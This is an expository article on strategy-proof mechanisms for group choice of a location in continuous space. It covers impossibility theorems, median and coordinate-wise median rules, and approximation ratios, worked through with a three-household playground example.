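# Strategy-proof auctions for choosing a location in a continuous space

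## The problem of agreeing on one point

Groups often have to agree on one point in a continuous range, such as a site for a school, a temperature for an open-plan office, or a split of a common fund between shares and bonds. Each member knows privately how much every possible point is worth to them. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules for such decisions on the assumption that people will misstate their wishes when doing so benefits them. One solution is a strategy-proof auction, in which each member bids a function that gives a money value for every possible point. The organiser chooses the point with the highest total value and sets payments so that nobody gains by lying about their function.

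Three households must agree on where to put one playground on a plane. Their favourite points, which economists call peaks, are (0, 0) for household A, (6, 0) for household B and (0, 9) for household C. Each household's loss, measured in money, equals the squared distance from its peak to the playground, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. No household knows the others' peaks, and neither does the town that has to build the playground.

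### The parts of the problem

*A Neural Network Auction For Group Decision Making Over a Continuous Space* (Bachrach, Gemp and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem in general form. The group chooses a point from a location space D, which for the households is the plane. Each participant i has a valuation function v_i, where v_i(x) is the money value to i of the group choosing the point x. For household B, v_B(x) is minus the squared distance from x to (6, 0). The paper calls a valuation function a "heatmap", since one can colour each spot on a map by how much a participant likes it.

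A mechanism is a pair of rules that the designer announces before anyone reports anything. The choice rule turns the reports into one point of D, and the payment rule turns them into an amount that each participant pays, which can be zero or negative. An ordinary vote is a mechanism in which all payments are zero.

The usual goal is to choose the point with the greatest welfare, meaning the sum of all participants' valuations of that point, not counting payments. Each participant's utility is assumed to be quasi-linear, meaning it equals their valuation of the chosen point minus their payment. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan acknowledges that this requires money to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, and people to be able to transfer it. He considers the assumption fairly reasonable in many circumstances.

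A mechanism is strategy-proof, or truthful, if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let x and t be the point and the payment when participant i reports v_i honestly, and let x′ and t′ be the point and the payment when i reports anything else, with everyone else's reports unchanged. Strategy-proofness requires v_i(x) − t ≥ v_i(x′) − t′ in every case. This condition is strong because it must hold even when the others lie, so participants do not need to guess what their neighbours will do.

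### The best point, and how to steal it

With squared losses, the point of greatest welfare is the average of the peaks, here (2, 3). If m is the average, the squared distance from any point x to a peak p equals the squared distance from x to m, plus the squared distance from m to p, plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel when summed over all the peaks, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The total loss for the three households is therefore 78 plus three times the squared distance from x to (2, 3), which is smallest when x is (2, 3).

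| Playground at | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 13 | 25 | 40 | 78 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 36 | 81 | 117 |
| (6, 0) | 36 | 0 | 117 | 153 |
| (0, 9) | 81 | 117 | 0 | 198 |

*Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) connects the least-squares criterion with the centroid in geometry and the centre of mass in physics. It also cites a proof by Holzman that, on a line or a tree-shaped network, this criterion is the only objective that meets three modest requirements, one of which is that a place everybody names should win. The proof is a reason to favour the criterion, but it is not evidence that real households' losses grow with the square of the distance, and other loss functions put the best point somewhere else.

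Suppose the town asks for the three peaks, builds at their average and charges nothing. If everyone is honest, C's loss is 40. But if C reports (−6, 27), the first coordinates average (0 + 6 − 6)/3 = 0 and the second coordinates average (0 + 0 + 27)/3 = 9, so the town builds the playground at (0, 9), exactly where C wants it. C's loss falls from 40 to 0, while the combined loss of A and B rises from 38 to 198.

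When the rule is to take the average, any participant can move the outcome to a chosen point by multiplying that point by the number of participants, subtracting the sum of everyone else's reports, and reporting the result. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) calls a rule "arbitrarily manipulable" when a single voter can bring about any target, whatever the others report, and uses the average as its standard example. C needs to know the other two reports to hit (0, 9) exactly, but can gain just by knowing roughly which way the average lies and exaggerating in the opposite direction.

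A and B can do the same arithmetic, and then the reports never settle, because each household can always find a report that brings the playground to its own door, and the three peaks are different. The town could limit the exaggeration by accepting only reports that lie on its map, but the edge of the map would then influence the result. On a square map with coordinates from 0 to 9, B reports (9, 0), A and C can do no better than report the truth, and the playground goes to (3, 3). With the same households on a map with coordinates from −10 to 10, the reports can settle at (−5, −5), (10, −5) and (−5, 10). Their average is (0, 0), A's favourite, and the total loss is 117.

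This problem is not new. The biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes a 1907 paper in which Galton, the Victorian statistician, considered juries that assess damages and committees that fix a sum of money. Each member proposes a figure, and the group must settle on one. The chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's objection that the average gives power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. A strategic participant can gain the same power by naming an extreme figure.

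### Temperatures, funds and unwanted neighbours

The location can also be a point on a scale, such as a room's temperature. *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (Zhang, Lam and Wang, 2014) gives the example of three office workers whose ideal temperatures are 23, 25 and 26 °C. If the room is set to the average of their votes, honest votes give 24.7 °C. The worker who prefers 23 °C can lower this to 24 °C by voting for 21 °C, or to exactly 23 °C by voting for 18 °C. *smartSDH* (Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues, 2020) motivates an office experiment with a similar example about lighting, in which one person votes for 100% and the other, who wants 75%, votes for 50% to bring the average to 75%.

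For a shared fund, each point is a mix of k assets, written as k nonnegative proportions that add up to 1. With two assets the possible mixes form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. Bachrach and colleagues consider several managers whose different forecasts of profit and risk lead them to put different money values on each mix. A public budget can be described the same way, with schools and parks in place of shares and bonds. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) studies how voters can divide a budget of 1 among any number of alternatives, without payments, under rules that reward honest reports.

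Dutch pension funds face a version of this problem. *The impact of uncertainty in risk preferences and risk capacities* (Balter, van den Goorbergh and Schweizer, 2023) explains that new Dutch law requires funds to find out how much risk their members want to bear and to adjust the collective investments accordingly. *How much risk are participants willing and able to take* (Kortleve, 2025) reports on surveys that the pension manager PGGM ran for several funds. Members placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 and could see at once how their choice changed their expected pension and its range of outcomes. About 10% of the people invited finished the survey. The law calls for a minimum and maximum level of risk for each age group, which can span at most five years, so everyone in a group is subject to the same range whether or not they answered. Unlike in an auction, nobody pays, and the funds'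 boards make the final decision.

In all these cases, people have a favourite point and like an outcome less the farther it is from that point. Preferences about facilities don't always follow this pattern. Bachrach and colleagues mention a factory that one person wants nearby because they work there and another wants far away because of the noise. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, survey research on "obnoxious" facilities such as waste plants, and on groups in which only some members find a facility desirable.

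Suppose the three households are now choosing a site for a noisy workshop. A gains the squared distance from (0, 0), while B and C still lose the squared distance from their peaks. A no longer has a peak on an unbounded plane, because A always prefers a site farther away. The group still has a best point at (6, 9), the corner of the rectangle opposite A, where A gains 117, B loses 81 and C loses 36. An organiser who had asked each household only for a location and averaged the answers would have put the workshop at (2, 3), much too close to A.

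### Why a continuum is not just a long list

Many working systems offer a few options instead of a continuum. In the smartSDH experiment, 27 employees shared an office with only three light settings. *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings* has each occupant state a willingness to pay for keeping the temperature, lowering it by one degree and raising it by one degree. With only three options, each person writes down three numbers, and the organiser adds up the numbers for each option and picks the one with the largest total.

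Nobody can write down a number for every point of a plane. A fine grid is tolerable for a small map but quickly becomes unworkable in higher dimensions. A fund with ten assets, each in steps of one percentage point, has more than four trillion possible mixes. A short list of points may leave out the best one. If the town offers only the three households' peaks as sites, the best available is (0, 0), with a total loss of 117, when 78 was possible.

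Participants therefore have to report their preferences in some compressed form. The most popular choice is to report only the peak, which leaves out how much a participant minds moving away from it. Suppose C's losses are twice as steep as the others' because C's children will use the playground most. The three peaks stay the same, but the best point moves from (2, 3) to (1.5, 4.5). Kortleve notes that in the pension surveys, someone may name 5 as their preferred risk level and be comfortable with anything from 2 to 8. Another member with the same peak might mind any move away from 5.

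Wagner and Meir (2023), in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, describe a parent who hardly uses public transport and wants a city budget split 60% to education, 30% to parks and 10% to transport. A 70/20/10 split and a 60/20/20 split are equally far from this ideal if the differences in each category are added up, but the parent will probably prefer the first because it gives more money to schools. A rule that treats the two as equal can therefore leave the parent with a reason to lie that its designer did not account for.

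A more detailed report needs a more expressive format, such as a formula with a few adjustable numbers or, as in the system of Bachrach and colleagues, a neural network that learns each participant's function from sample points. The organiser then has to search for the best point, because a continuous space has no list of options to check one by one. Squared losses are an exception, since the best point is an average and can be calculated directly. With general functions, the total may have several peaks, and a method that climbs from its starting point can stop at a lower one. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their system.

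### What the designer has to settle first

The designer first has to decide whether payments are possible, since C could then be charged for the harm done to A and B. Nisan's use of money as a yardstick is easy to accept for businesses choosing a shared car park, but harder to accept for a school or a park. Wagner and Meir object that people may not value outcomes in money, in which case subtracting a payment from that value is meaningless. They also find it unreasonable to charge residents merely to keep them honest when a community divides up its taxes. In some settings participants can be paid instead, as when Konstantakopoulos and colleagues model lighting incentives as payments to the occupants, such as gift cards.

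Without payments, the designer is restricted to rules that use only the reports, and must determine which of them resist C's trick and how much welfare they give up. With payments, the designer must collect functions, compute the best point and a set of prices, and dispose of the money raised. If C can expect a refund that depends on C's own report, C has a reason to shade the report again. Staying out is also less simple than in an ordinary auction, where a bidder who walks away gets nothing and loses nothing, because an office worker who declines to vote on the lights still has to sit under them.

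## Why no vote works when preferences are unrestricted

A cleverer voting rule than the average won't solve the town's problem unless the designer knows something about people's preferences in advance. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this independently. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) trace the study of strategic voting back to Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull.

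### The theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that use neither payments nor chance. The textbook version has finitely many alternatives and lets participants rank them in any order. The range of a rule is the set of alternatives it can choose as the reports vary. Under these conditions, every strategy-proof rule with at least three alternatives in its range is dictatorial, meaning that it chooses one particular participant's favourite alternative in the range, whatever the others report.

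The result requires at least three points in the range. Moreno and Moscoso (2010) point out in *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms for Economies with Public Goods* that with two points, majority voting is strategy-proof and has no dictator. The town could therefore announce two finalists before anyone reports, say (0, 0) and (6, 0), and hold a majority vote in which no household gains by misreporting. Households A and C would choose (0, 0), although (2, 3) would be better for the group. A rule with one point in its range is also strategy-proof, because reports cannot change the outcome.

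Changing the ballot format doesn't help, because Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for procedures in general, including those that use points, grades or several rounds of bargaining. If each participant in such a procedure had a strategy that was best whatever the others did, the town could ask for everyone's preferences and play those strategies for them, which would amount to a strategy-proof vote.

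### Why it holds

When only A and B vote, B's option set contains every point the rule could choose as B's report varies and A's stays fixed. As Barberà puts it in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant the best point in their option set. If it gave B anything less, B would gain by submitting a report that leads to a better point.

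A strategy-proof rule must also choose any point p in its range that everybody ranks first. Moreno (1994) proves this in *Strategy-Proof Mechanisms with Monotonic Preferences* by starting from reports at which the rule chooses p and switching the participants one by one to rankings with p on top. No switch can move the outcome away from p, because the participant who switched would then gain by going back to the old report.

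B's option set therefore always contains A's favourite point p, since B can get p by also ranking it first. The rest of the proof shows that the set has only two possible shapes.

1. B's option set depends only on A's favourite. Suppose A has two rankings with p on top, and B can get q under one of them but not under the other. Let B rank q first and p second. An A who truly holds the ranking that leads to q would get p by submitting the other one.
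2. The option set is either p alone or the whole range. Suppose it contains q but not r. Let A rank p first and r above q, and let B rank r first and q second. B cannot get r, so the rule chooses q. If A ranks r first instead, both have r on top and the rule chooses r, which A prefers to q.
3. The same shape applies whatever A's favourite is. Suppose B can get only p when A's favourite is p, but can get anything when A's favourite is q. Take a third point r. Let A rank q first, p second and r last, and let B rank r first. An honest A ends up with r, while an A who claims to like p best gets p.

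A is the dictator if B's option set always contains only A's favourite, and B is the dictator if it is always the whole range. Step 3 requires a third point, so the theorem doesn't apply to votes between two finalists.

For larger groups, Demuynck (2026) uses induction in *Lecture 2*, a set of university lecture notes. Requiring two participants to submit identical reports gives a strategy-proof rule for a group with one fewer member, and that rule must have a dictator. He then shows that this dictator, or one member of the merged pair, also dictates in the original group.

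### Continuity and convexity on a map

Moving the playground by a metre usually changes its value to a household only slightly, so many of the rankings that the theorem allows can't occur. For example, nobody ranks r first and q second, because the points right next to r are nearly as good as r and so better than q. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, explain that the original proofs don't work here because they rely on moving two alternatives into the top two places.

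According to Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, if participants may hold any continuous preferences and a rule has more than two possible outcomes, then the rule is either dictatorial or manipulable. The set of alternatives, D, can be any metric space, meaning any set with a distance between its points. This result coincides with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem only when the number of alternatives is finite. Requiring continuity removes some of the true preferences that a rule has to handle, but it also removes some of the possible lies, so neither theorem follows from the other.

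The argument with option sets still works if B's valuation has two hills, a taller one at r and a lower one at q, and is low everywhere else. B's option set must contain its boundary, because if a boundary point were missing, a B who valued that point most would have no best option in the set. So if r lies outside the set, a small disc around r does too. The taller hill fits inside that disc, so the best point B can get is q, as in step 2.

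Whether the theorem applies to the playground therefore depends on whether households can have valuations with two hills. They might, since a parent with children at two schools may want the playground beside either school and have no use for one halfway between.

Suppose the town knows there are no such parents. Economists call preferences convex if the points at least as good as any given point form a region without holes or dents. Squared losses are convex, since those regions are discs around the peak. The two-hill parent's preferences are not convex, and neither are those of a household that wants a noisy workshop as far away as possible. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, shows that even when all preferences are continuous and convex, any strategy-proof rule whose possible outcomes span more than one dimension must still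 have a dictator.

For a map, this means that the points in the range do not all lie on one straight line. Moreno and Moscoso (2001), in *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies*, explain that the condition makes every ranking of some three outcomes possible. If three sites lie on a straight road, nobody with convex preferences can rank the middle one last, but if they are the corners of a triangle, a household can rank them in any of the six orders, depending on where it lives. A bend in the road is enough to meet the condition, since a household inside the bend may be closer to both ends than to the middle.

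Zhou's theorem covers a plane or a fund with three assets, but not a thermostat or a fund with two. It also requires that the households could have any convex preferences, which is its weakness. Bossert and Weymark report Border and Jordan's result that non-dictatorial rules exist when losses are quadratic and separable, meaning that a household's favourite east-west position does not depend on how far north the site is. These rules decide each coordinate separately. Plain squared distance is separable. But for a household beside a river that runs diagonally across the map, the best east-west position may well shift as the site moves north. Moreno notes that Zhou's conclusion already holds once all quadratic losses are possible, including non-separable ones.

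Moreno and Moscoso study public budgets when everybody wants more of every good. With two goods, they construct strategy-proof rules that have no dictator. With three or more goods and a fixed budget, they find that a strategy-proof rule must give one person their favourite budget every time if it never misses a chance to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

### A reasonable rule, manipulated

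Suppose the town asks each household for its whole valuation function over the square map with coordinates from 0 to 9. It rescales each function so that the household's worst point on the map scores 0 and its peak scores 1, then builds where the total score is highest. Rescaling prevents a household from gaining influence by naming huge sums. If every household reports honestly, the playground goes at about (2.5, 2.7), where the total loss is 79, almost the minimum of 78.

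B can instead report a spike, with a score of 1 at (6, 0) that falls to 0 at a distance of 1 and stays there. With the honest scores of 0.78 from A and 0.28 from C, the total at (6, 0) is 2.06. Outside the spike, the scores of A and C total at most 1.75, at the point halfway between their peaks, so the playground goes to (6, 0). B's loss falls from about 20 to 0, while the total loss rises from 79 to 153. The spike has a single hill and is convex, so the town couldn't reject it for having an implausible shape.

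A can reply with a spike at (0, 0). That site then scores 1.5 against 1.28 for B's, because C's honest scores favour A's peak over B's. C now faces a loss of 81 and has a reason to send a spike too. Once C does, the three peaks tie with a score of 1 each. If the town breaks the tie by lot, the choice among the three peaks ignores the households' preferences over the rest of the map, and C's expected loss is (81 + 117 + 0)/3 = 66.

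### Drawing lots

A lottery of this kind is strategy-proof if the town uses it from the start. Each household writes down its peak, the town draws one, and a household can only lose by reporting a false peak. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, determined how much more randomization can achieve. In his setting, voters rank a finite list of alternatives without ties, the ballots determine a probability for each alternative, and voters judge lotteries by expected utility.

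Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes in which a single voter has all the influence and schemes that confine the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. One example is to draw two alternatives from a hat and let a majority decide between them. If there are at least three alternatives, and the scheme must give no chance to an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative, only random dictatorship remains, in which the designer fixes each voter's probability in advance, draws one voter, and carries out that voter's first choice. Gibbard considered such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

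Drawing one of the three peaks with equal odds treats everyone alike, but the expected total loss is (117 + 153 + 198)/3 = 156, exactly twice the minimum. With squared losses, the expected total is always twice the minimum, because the extra loss from building at a peak instead of the average, averaged over all the peaks, equals the minimum itself.

| Household | Expected loss if the town draws a peak | Loss at (2, 3) |
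|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 13 |
| B | 51 | 25 |
| C | 66 | 40 |

Every household would rather have the playground at (2, 3) for certain than take part in the draw. Gibbard shows that, with three or more alternatives, a strategy-proof scheme that never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer another one must have an ordinary dictator, fixed in advance.

Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that a mechanism that satisfies a unanimity condition and limits the role of chance is also either manipulable or dictatorial.

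The problem is worse when preferences can include ties. Suppose a household is equally happy with any site within ten minutes' walk. If the town draws that household, it still has to pick a point within that area, and a careless pick may miss one the neighbours would prefer. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under much weaker versions of strategy-proofness.

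### The other ways out

A designer who wants neither a dictator nor a lottery can restrict the preferences, allow payments or put up with some manipulation.

Restricting the preferences requires knowing something about the participants before they report. For example, if the points lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, median rules are strategy-proof without a dictator. The guarantee does not cover any participant whose real preferences fall outside the assumed class.

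Mechanisms with payments also rely on restricted preferences. Participants in them rank pairs of a point and a payment, and quasi-linear utility rules out most of the possible rankings. Moreno and Moscoso show that this assumption is essential. If a participant's taste for money may vary with the chosen point in any continuous way, then every strategy-proof mechanism with at least three points in its range is dictatorial, even with payments.

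One argument for tolerating some manipulation is that the theorems establish only that somebody could gain by lying in at least one conceivable situation, not how often such situations arise or how much the liar gains. Bonifacio (2023) proves the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem using a trade-off, among efficient rules that look only at reported peaks, between how manipulable a rule is and how much dictatorial power it gives a participant. A designer can choose a rule between the two extremes.

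Another compromise is to require only that honesty be the best policy on average, given what each participant believes about the others. The designer then has to know those beliefs, and Moreno and Moscoso cite Robert Wilson's objection that it may be too much to assume that everybody's beliefs are common knowledge. They also cite John Ledyard's result that if honesty is the best policy on average for every set of beliefs people might hold, it must almost always be the best policy whatever the others report. A designer who avoids assuming particular beliefs in this way is therefore looking for a strategy-proof rule again.

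## Median rules, and what choosing without payments costs

A town can choose a site without a dictator or a lottery if all the possible sites lie along one road and every household's preferences are single-peaked. This means that each household has a favorite site, its peak, and likes other sites less the farther they lie from it in either direction. The town can then collect the peaks and build at the median.

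### Why the median works on a line

In the office where three workers want 23, 25 and 26 °C, the median is 25 °C. The worker who wants 23 °C could lower an average by voting for 18 °C, but this wouldn't change the median, because 25 is still the middle vote. That worker can move the median only by voting above 25 °C, which makes the room warmer. Likewise, the worker who wants 26 °C can only make the room colder, and the one who wants 25 °C already has that temperature. Lying never helps a worker, however the others vote and even if somebody minds heat more than cold. Chan and colleagues add in their survey that even a group that plans its lies together cannot make all its members better off.

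The median also minimises the total distance to the peaks. If the office turns the thermostat up from 25 to 25.5 °C, two of the three workers are half a degree farther from their peaks, and the third is at most half a degree closer. The same argument holds for any odd number of people, since more than half of the peaks lie at or below the median and more than half at or above it. The distances add up to 3 degrees at 25 °C, compared with 3.33 at the average.

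With an even number of people, every point between the two middle peaks minimises total distance, and the designer has to say in advance which of the two middle peaks counts. Choosing their midpoint would again let people gain by exaggerating. If two households have peaks at 0 and 10, the household at 10 can report 20 and move the site from 5 to 10.

### Phantom votes

The designer can also add fixed votes, called phantom votes, before taking the median. They act like participants who never change their minds, so the argument for honesty still holds. With three workers and two phantom votes, the outcome depends on where the phantoms sit:

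| Phantom votes | All five votes in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One at each end of the scale | lowest, 23, 25, 26, highest | 25 °C |
| Both at 24 °C | 23, 24, 24, 25, 26 | 24 °C |
| Both at the bottom of the scale | lowest, lowest, 23, 25, 26 | 23 °C |

With two phantoms at 24 °C, the room is set to 24 °C unless all three workers want it warmer or all three want it colder. If both phantoms are instead at the bottom of the range, the rule always chooses the lowest temperature any worker prefers.

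Suppose a rule asks n people for their peaks, treats them alike, and never picks a point when everybody would prefer another. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if such a rule is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences, it is the median of the n peaks and n − 1 phantom votes. *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line* (Lu, Luo and Zhang, 2024) recounts that later economists removed the assumption that the rule asks only for peaks. Collecting whole valuation functions would therefore not give the designer any more strategy-proof rules.

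The proof is short for two people on a scale from 0 to 10. Let α be the outcome when one reports 0 and the other reports 10. With the report of 10 held fixed, the other person's option set consists of the points they can reach by varying their report.

1. Someone with a peak at 0 gets the lowest point in the set, so that point is α. The set also contains 10, because the rule must choose 10 when both people ask for it.
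2. The set has no gaps. Somebody with a peak inside a gap would prefer one edge or the other depending on how steeply their losses rise on each side, and a rule that sees only peaks can't tell which. The person therefore gets their peak x if it lies above α, and α otherwise.
3. Now hold x fixed and let the other person vary their report. Reporting 10 gives the larger of x and α, which must be the highest point they can reach, so anyone with a peak above it gets the same point.
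4. If both peaks lie below α, the mirror image of this argument gives the higher of the two. In every case the outcome is the median of the two peaks and α.

A designer who is willing to treat people differently has more rules to choose from. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, describe these rules using lists of winning groups. For every point on the scale, the designer lists the groups that can push the outcome at least that far. The rule then picks the highest point whose supporters, meaning the people who want an outcome at least that high, form a listed group. If the lists consist of all majorities, the result is the ordinary median. If they consist of all groups that include one particular person, that person is a dictator.

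### Medians on a map

On a plane, the town can take the median of the east-west coordinates and the median of the north-south coordinates separately. With households at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 9), both medians are 0, so the playground goes to (0, 0), A's peak. The households' distances to the playground add up to 0 + 6 + 9 = 15. The lowest possible total is about 14.51, at roughly (1.6, 1.4).

This coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked and, like squared distance, separable, because lying can then only move a coordinate away from the value the liar wants. Barberà and colleagues credit the converse to Border and Jordan, who proved it in 1983. It applies when the possible points form a box, so that the coordinates can vary independently, and households may hold any separable preferences that improve steadily along a straight line towards the peak. Every strategy-proof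 rule that picks a point whenever everyone asks for it then chooses each coordinate separately, using some version of the median.

The guarantee fails without separability. Suppose a road runs north-west from household B at (6, 0), so that B minds a site to the north-west less than one due west. Let B's loss be (x − 6)² + y² + (x − 6)y. If B reports honestly, the site is (0, 0) and B's loss is 36. B cannot gain by changing the east-west coordinate, but the north-south coordinate is the median of 0, 9 and B's report, so B can set it anywhere from 0 to 9. By reporting (6, 3), B moves the site to (0, 3) and cuts its loss to 36 + 9 − 18 = 27. If a town cannot rule out tilted losses like this one, the impossibility theorems apply again.

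Whether a median rule always chooses a possible point also depends on the shape of the set. Suppose three managers share a fund of three assets, and each wants to split it equally between a different pair of assets. The median share of every asset is 50%, so the shares add up to an impossible 150% of the fund. Barberà and colleagues work out which median rules always choose a possible point when the set is not a box. For some shapes, the only such rules give a few participants a great deal of power, but there is nearly always one without a dictator.

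Losses that depend only on straight-line distance are separable whichever way the axes point, so the town may rotate the axes, as long as it does so before anyone reports. If it rotates them by 45 degrees, the same three households get a playground at (3, 3). The total distance is slightly higher, at 15.19, but the total squared distance is 81, close to the minimum of 78.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) collect the characterisations for this case in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*. With an odd number of people on a plane, a strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike and never picks a point when everyone prefers another must be a coordinate-wise median along some pair of axes. If the last condition is relaxed so that the rule only has to pick a point when everyone asks for it, the designer may add n − 1 phantom points to the median,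 where n is the number of people.

Unlike the median on a line, these rules are open to collusion. If B and C both report (3, 4.5), the point halfway between them, two of the three reports agree in each coordinate and the site goes there. B's distance falls from 6 to 5.41 and C's from 9 to 5.41, at A's expense. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2020) proves that in two or more dimensions, any deterministic rule that resists such collusion and respects unanimous requests is dictatorial. With n people, a dictatorial rule's total distance can be n − 1 times the minimum.

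### How far the rules fall short

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed in 2009 to measure what honesty costs with the approximation ratio, which is the worst case, over all possible peaks, of a rule's cost divided by the lowest possible cost. A ratio of 2 means that the rule never costs more than twice the minimum. The answer depends heavily on which cost the designer has in mind, as the playground at (0, 0) shows:

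| Cost to keep low | Best site | Cost there | Cost at (0, 0) | Cost at (0, 0) ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | (1.6, 1.4) | 14.51 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Total squared distance | (2, 3) | 78 | 117 | 1.50 |
| Greatest distance | (3, 4.5) | 5.41 | 9 | 1.66 |

**Total distance.** On a line, the median's ratio is 1. On a plane with an odd number n of people, Goel and Hann-Caruthers find that the coordinate-wise median has a ratio of √2·√(n² + 1)/(n + 1). They also find that no strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike and uses no chance has a lower ratio. For three people the ratio is √5/2, about 1.118, which occurs when the peaks are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is then (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while (0, 1) would give 4.47. As n grows, the ratio approaches √2, about 1.41.

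The factor is √2 because the coordinate-wise median minimises total city-block distance, the distance for people who can walk only parallel to the axes. A city-block route is never shorter than the straight line and at most √2 times as long, so the median's total straight-line distance is at most √2 times the minimum. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, improves on this by first turning the axes through a random angle. Averaged over all angles, a city-block route is 4/π times as long as the straight line, which lowers the ratio to about 1.27. The angle doesn't depend on the reports, so nobody gains by lying, even if they know the angle. Barak also proves that a lottery that picks only from the reported peaks cannot achieve a ratio below 4/π.

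Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, show that the ratio of the coordinate-wise median stays below 1.55 in any number of dimensions. Researchers had assumed that it grows to about √d in d dimensions, which would be more than 3 in ten dimensions.

The median doesn't always minimize total squared distance, even on a line. With 51 people at 0 and 50 at 1, the total is 50 at the median and about 25.2 at the average. Feldman and Wilf showed that the median's ratio on a line is 2. They also found a lottery with a ratio of 1.5, which picks the average of the peaks with probability one half and otherwise a peak drawn at random. For the three households, the lottery's expected total is (78 + 156)/2 = 117.

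The lottery is strategy-proof if people want to minimise their expected distance from the chosen location. Someone who exaggerates by one metre brings the average at most 1/n of a metre closer, and the lottery picks the average half the time, so the expected gain is at most 1/(2n) of a metre. But with probability 1/(2n) the lottery picks their own report, which is now a metre off, so the expected loss is 1/(2n) of a metre, at least as large as the gain.

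That balance fails if the households' losses are squared, as in the original playground example, because a small error in a household's own report adds almost nothing to its loss. C's expected loss is 53 if C honestly reports (0, 9), but 48 if C reports (−1.5, 13.5). Medians avoid this problem because they work for any loss that grows with distance.

*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) extends these results to the plane, where the coordinate-wise median again has a ratio of 2 for squared distance. Rotating the axes at random does not improve this ratio, because the squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared coordinate differences at every angle. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) calculates the exact ratio of the randomly rotated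 rule for a family of objectives between total and squared distance.

Minimizing the greatest distance anyone has to travel is the natural objective for an ambulance station, where the person farthest away matters most. Building at any reported peak has a ratio of at most 2, because two people can be no farther apart than twice the radius of the smallest circle around everybody. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategy-proof rule does better, even on a line. Their lottery for the line builds at the leftmost peak with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and halfway between them otherwise. Its ratio is 1.5, the lowest a strategy-proof lottery can achieve.

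On a plane, lotteries help much less. Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, using a large group spread equally over the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre. Wherever the site goes, its distances to the three corners add up to at least 3, so its expected distance from some corner is at least 1. Suppose the people at that corner are instead spread evenly around a circle of radius √3, centred on the corner and passing through the other two. The site cannot on average be closer to the corner than before, because people living at the corner would then gain by pretending to live on the circle. The person farthest from the site is therefore at an expected distance of at least about 1 + √3, although a site at the corner would leave nobody farther away than √3. So no strategy-proof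 lottery can have a ratio below 1 + 1/√3, about 1.577, for all group sizes.

Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, raise this bound to about 1.605 and show that it approaches 2 as the number of dimensions and people grows. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (2026) also concludes that no lottery can stay below 2 by a fixed margin in all cases. Known lotteries are close to that limit. For a hundred people in a plane, the best ratio Nguyễn and colleagues achieve is about 1.984.

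The ratios for large groups, where everyone's own loss is their distance from the site, are as follows:

| Cost to keep low | Line, no chance | Line, lottery | Plane, no chance | Plane, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Total squared distance | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Greatest distance | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | just under 2 |

### Building beside the road

The limits for greatest distance on a line assume that the facility must also be on the line. Gomes and colleagues point out that an antenna serving houses along a road can stand in a field beside it. They and, independently, Nguyễn and colleagues found that this freedom makes a better rule possible. The rule finds the midpoint between the two outermost reported houses and places the antenna directly out from it, at a right angle to the road, by half the distance between those houses. With houses at 0, 4 and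 10, the antenna goes 5 units along the road and 5 units away from it.

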